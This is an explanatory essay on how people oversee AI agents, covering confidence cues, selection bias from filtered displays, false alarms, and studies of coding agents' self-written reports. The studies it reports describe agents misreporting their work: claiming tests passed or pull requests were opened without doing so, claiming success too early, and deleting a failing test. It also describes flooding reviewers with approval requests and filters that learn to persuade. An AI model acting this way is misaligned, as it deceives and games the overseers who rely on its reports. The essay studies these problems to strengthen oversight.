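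Other experiments have had mixed results from displays alone. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with help from an AI system, and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, a label on each mission described the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Participants rejected more of the aid's advice when its confidence was lower, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the labels brought no overall benefit.

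A cue fails in the same way as a display if the system's estimate of its own reliability is wrong. Suppose dirt on the drone's camera reduces its success rate to 50%, but the system still estimates 90%. An operator who keeps pressing Auto gets no warning, while one who notices the problem and switches to Manual gets a message that switching might not be a good idea.

The drone experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers set the drone's reliability themselves. They also assumed that every participant performed equally well. A participant who was right only 40% of the time in the storm would have done better with the drone but would have received the same cue as everyone else.

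*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), from HRL Laboratories, examines how the quality of a system's confidence estimates affects trust. Participants worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. One measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The second classifier earned about 40% more trust and improved team performance by about 5%, although each of the two rounds had only eight participants.

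In the first round, the classifiers also adjusted to the person. They asked for help when their confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time a person ignored a request and rose by five each time a person stepped in without being asked. This reduces unwanted requests, but it treats the person's behaviour as correct. An overtrusting person who ignored ten requests in a row would bring the threshold down to zero, and the requests would stop.

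### Making people decide first

A designer who cannot rely on a detector can slow people down on every decision instead. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants. People either made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, waited for the recommendation, or had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with immediately showing the recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people with a high need for cognition.

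Having the operator decide first requires no estimate of anyone's reliability, which is its main advantage over a cue. But it takes time on every decision, even when the operator's trust is well placed. It suits tasks like judging a recommended route, where the operator can choose a route first and then compare the two. In the drone task, deciding first would mean inspecting every road by hand, which would leave little reason to use the automatic inspection.

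When people have to ask for advice, they can also miss advice they need. In Buçinca and colleagues' 2024 study, people with low need for cognition seldom asked for it.

Later evidence shows that deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent overreliance. Every participant in Srinivasan and Thomason's 2025 experiments did this, yet doctors still accepted wrong diagnoses more often when their trust was high.

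Srinivasan and Thomason reduced overreliance by imposing a ten-second pause for deliberation when participants' trust was high. The pause resembles the Australian advice to take more time, except that participants could not skip it, which may be why it worked. Pausing only at these moments also takes less time than slowing every decision. If trust is too high on 20 decisions out of 100, pausing on those takes 200 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds for pausing on all of them. Outside an experiment, the system would have to find those 20 decisions without asking people how much they trust it, and the estimates that Srinivasan and Thomason tried were not accurate enough to do so reliably.

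## How filtering can mislead the operator

Prompts and pauses can help an operator who misjudges the agent. But the information filter can cause even an operator who reasons carefully to misjudge the agent, because the filter determines which of the agent's cases the operator learns from.

### Judging the agent from selected cases

If an agent gets 76 of 80 routine cases right (95%) and 12 of 20 hard ones (60%), its overall accuracy is 88%. An operator who sees only the routine cases, perhaps because the display omits low-confidence answers, will expect 95% accuracy and trust the agent too much on hard cases. If the agent instead settles routine cases itself and passes on only the hard ones, the operator will expect 60% accuracy and rely on the agent too little in routine cases.

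The harm depends on how well the operators would do without the agent. In the table, each operator is assumed to get 75% of both routine and hard cases right alone, and to follow the agent only when they believe it is more accurate than that.

| Cases the operator has seen | Expected accuracy of the agent | What the operator does | Routine right (of 80) | Hard right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
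| Routine only | 95% on everything | Accepts every answer | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Hard only | 60% on everything | Works alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Both, in one average | 88% on everything | Accepts every answer | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Both, with separate figures | 95% on routine, 60% on hard | Accepts routine answers, does hard cases alone | 76 | 15 | 91 |

A fair mixture of cases helps only if the display shows separate figures for each kind of case and the operator can tell which kind they are dealing with.

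Here underreliance produces 16 more mistakes than the best result, while overtrust produces only 3 more. The operator who accepts everything gets 4 routine and 8 hard cases wrong, and the one who works alone gets 20 routine and 5 hard cases wrong. Accepting everything is therefore worse than working alone if a mistake on a hard case does more than about five times as much damage as one on a routine case.

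Either filter can mislead the operator even when the agent uses it carefully and honestly. Leaving out routine cases saves the operator time but skews their view of the agent. Sending only messages that would change a decision has a similar effect, since the operator then sees the agent mainly when the two disagree. Ambiguous details may have made some convoy operators complacent, but an operator can also draw the wrong conclusion from a selection in which every item is clear and true.

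### Frequent false alarms

When danger is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 stretches of road are dangerous, and a sensitive alarm goes off on 90% of the dangerous stretches and 10% of the safe ones. It gives 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one in six is true. A stricter alarm detects 15 of the 20 dangerous stretches and gives 10 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms are true.

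An alarm that detects more dangers can protect people less, because operators who repeatedly get false alarms tend to answer later alarms slowly or ignore them. If operators responded only as often as past alarms had been true, they would act on about 3 of the 18 dangers that the sensitive alarm detected, but on 9 of the 15 that the stricter one detected. Real operators will not follow that rule exactly.

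The sensitive alarm is better for an operator who wants to rely on silence. When no alarm sounds, the chance of danger is about 0.2% with the sensitive alarm and 0.5% with the stricter one. A display could use both thresholds, interrupting the operator only above the stricter one and listing weaker warnings for later.

Language-model agents raise the same problem when they pause for approval before a risky command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models each request as using up some of the reviewer's limited attention. In the model, asking more often improves safety up to a point, then reduces it. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The model uses no human data, and Turan presents the results as a reason to run a study with people. Fong and colleagues' 2003 study offers some support, since one driver answered the robot's repeated questions only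 when the robot would not move without an answer.

### When the agent writes its own report

Developers often judge a coding agent's work from its final message, so the language model that did the work also selects the evidence they use to judge it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) measures how much of the work these messages cover. It analyses 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The software around the agent records each call automatically, so the agent does not control the wording of the log.

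The researchers used a language model to split each final report into claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. They also gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading or writing. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 against the real logs, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log.

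Both figures depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even if the claim is "updated all twelve configuration files", so a report with four claims can match at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. If all four claims match, the report's F1 score is 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14. The study therefore shows that the reports are very short compared with the logs, but these scores are little evidence of whether the reports leave out the wrong things.

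According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. In the paper's regression, however, reports left out slightly more of the actions (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

For sessions in which agents stated a plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. An agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skip the tests and still report running them.

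The correlation between departing from the plan and this kind of drift was 0.55, but part of it follows from how the researchers defined their measures. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, it also contains any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan, so the report cannot resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. That becomes possible only when the agent departs from the plan. The drift measure would therefore rise somewhat with departures even if agents did not tend to rewrite events to fit their plans.

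### A claim checker that was too lenient

A false statement in a report can do more harm than an omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to detect false statements, but their method failed. They used fixed rules to judge 45% of the claims and a language model to judge most of the others, then checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand. The model had rated 67% of these claims as supported by the log, while the human coder rated only 36% as supported.

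The checker and the human coder agreed on 56% of the sampled claims. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the checker's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The human coder's figures cannot replace that estimate, because the sample included only claims that the rules could not match.

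Most of the unsupported claims found by hand-checking reported a result when the log did not contain the action that would have produced it. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

All the sessions involved coding agents, and 83% used one product, Claude Code. The researchers considered including two collections of other computer tasks, but one contained no text written by the agent and they did not process the other in time. Their figures may therefore not apply to agents that plan convoy routes or divert aircraft. Those agents may write much shorter logs.

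Developers' complaints provide separate evidence of false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including most of the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Because this figure excludes reports that nobody challenged, including false ones that nobody noticed, it does not measure the share of all reports that are false.

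Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of such episodes fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Part of the rise may be due to command-line sessions becoming more common, since inaccurate reports made up a larger share of episodes there.

### Omission and ordinary summarising

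A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be nearly as long as the log, and the developer would gain little from it. Omitting an action matters if knowing about it would have changed what the developer did next.

Suppose an agent read 40 files, made 18 edits and deleted a test that kept failing. One report lists 30 of the reads and edits but not the deletion, so it omits 49% of the actions. Another lists only the fix for the date error and the deletion of a failing test, so it omits 97%. The second report is far more useful despite omitting more. The high average omission rate in real reports is therefore not evidence of a fault, but leaving out even one line can be a serious fault if the operator needed to know about that action.

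*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harmful omissions. The researchers tested whether eight language models could find the choices in an agent's work that a user ought to verify. In one part of the test, the models saw records of real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the choice that prompted the objection, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

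The best score on any of the three measures for this part was 0.61 out of 1. Grouping related evidence in the record usually improved the results, but the models still missed much of what mattered to users. An agent that writes its own report also has to judge what matters. Some harmful omissions may therefore happen because the agent does not recognise important information, even if it has no tendency to hide it.

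### How people check an agent's work

A short report can do harm because developers don't routinely check the log as well. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company. One participant read and approved every line of code. Others checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's explanations. One was satisfied when the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

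Relying on an agent's plan is risky if agents drop more than a quarter of their planned steps. Passing tests can also mislead operators. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to what programs were supposed to do, and all of them passed the programs' existing tests.

Operators may not check an agent's work more when it gives them more detail. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One felt that following it closely would make them the AI's maintainer rather than its user.

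In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. Three read the agent's plan closely. While the agent worked, some looked away or moved on without reading its messages, and at the end the engineers mainly checked whether the output looked right. None could later say how many functions the script contained, though users of a short script may have no reason to count them. More worryingly, only two understood what the first function did. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern.

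### A better display that raised confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how people check an agent that browses the web. Each of its three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's standard display, which lists its steps with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

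The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text linking statements to screenshots, and a specification listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable, although it had made a mistake in carrying out a step.

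In the third study, a new display combined the specification with links to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments (of 48) | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
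| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display, but only because they accepted more right answers. They didn't catch more errors, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They did catch errors about 40 seconds faster.

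The marks beside each requirement may have contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand to match the agent's account, even when it was wrong, so a green check mark could appear beside a requirement the agent had not met. The study had only 11 missed errors for each display, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and the confidence interval for the rise runs from almost zero to very large.

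Visible signs of failure seem to help more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Some of its code was correct, some caused a visible failure, and some contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some did only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

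It may also be easier to prevent a bad action than to get people to correct it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once such an action was visible.

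### Filters that learn to persuade

A designer who cannot easily measure whether operators decide well may train a filter on something simpler, such as how often operators accept the agent's advice or how much they say they trust it. Both measures can reward persuasion. For example, a hypothetical agent gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and can present its answers in two ways.

| Presentation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Pair right (of 100) |
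|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against | 75 | 5 | 80% | 90 |
| Reasons in favour only | 79 | 19 | 98% | 80 |

A filter that learns from what the operator accepts will present only the reasons in favour of a recommendation, even though the operator and agent together then do no better than the agent alone. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and every reason given may be true, so checking the messages one at a time would not reveal the problem.

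Training on ratings or acceptance would also discourage methods that reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, such as the unpopular designs Buçinca and colleagues used to slow people down and the counter-explanations Srinivasan and Thomason tested. It would favour displays like those with which convoy operators reported the most trust and accepted the most bad advice.

Training may already have a similar effect on agents' reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that current methods may reward responses that claim a task is complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure, but they did not test this explanation. None of the studies described here trained a filter on acceptance or on reported trust, so the size of the effect is unknown.

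The accuracy of the operator's final decisions is a better training target than acceptance. Giacchetta and colleagues used this target when they trained their policy on people's error rates. It requires knowing which decisions were right, so when results arrive late or never, a fixed filter is probably safer than one that learns from acceptance.

### Possible safeguards

A display could always show deletions, changes to tests, facts the agent looked for and did not find, and any assumptions it made instead, regardless of what the filter hides. This need not add much reading. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 1,148 tool calls, about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo.

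The closest test is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which used a new display that always listed the agent's assumptions. Participants liked the list but caught no more errors. A single warning about a deleted file might work better than a long list of assumptions, but the study did not test this. A fixed list also covers only the risks its designer thought of.

A log that the agent does not write protects against a false report only if someone checks it. Even with access to the agent's full text and screenshots, participants using the standard web-agent display missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed result that no logged action could have verified. For example, the display would mark "all tests pass" if the agent never ran the tests.

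They did not test this with users, and their own checker accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. A display that marked claims using the checker's judgments would have made more than half of the unsupported ones appear sound. Sun and colleagues found that their method of organising the record helped language models find important choices. They illustrate its use in five research tasks but do not report an experiment on whether it helps people.

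An operator can address selection bias by reviewing a random sample of the cases the agent withheld. The operator who saw only hard cases could also review 20 routine ones chosen at random. The agent would typically get about 19 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% to almost 100% for its accuracy on routine cases. This is enough to show that the 60% rate on hard cases does not apply to routine ones. The display should report accuracy for the two groups separately.

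Small samples often miss rare failures. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of withheld cases, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one. It takes about 300 cases to raise that chance to 95%. Someone also has to check whether the agent was right in each case, which may take longer than reading its answer.

None of the experiments described here tested this safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends the related safeguard of measuring how well human supervision works in practice. It also argues that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it. If so, operators might benefit from solving some of the sampled cases themselves before seeing the agent's answer.

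The simplest safeguard is to tell operators that the display is incomplete, with a line such as "20 of 100 cases shown; the agent handled 80 routine cases". An operator who reads this has less reason to judge the agent's routine work by its performance on hard cases. But operators can't tell from the notice how well the agent did on the other 80, so the notice works best together with a random sample.

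The wording of such a notice may matter. Wolczynski and colleagues told one group that the AI would advise only when it was likely to help, although it withheld advice at random. Confident participants in that group accepted more of its later advice. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the notice, but telling operators that a filter works well may raise their trust whether or not it does. A plain count of what the display leaves out would avoid that claim, though the experiment did not include one.

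### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the design must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. The article does not require a particular display or prohibit filtering.

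Awareness alone may not help much. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), telling participants when their trust was inappropriate did not make their decisions more accurate. Other parts of Article 14 are more relevant to filtering. Dhanorkar and colleagues point to its requirement that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and detect anomalies. An operator who sees only the agent's routine successes would struggle to do either.

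These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 would not cover a convoy planner like RoboLeader, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also would not normally cover a coding agent that a developer uses for ordinary software, because the Act does not list this use as high-risk.
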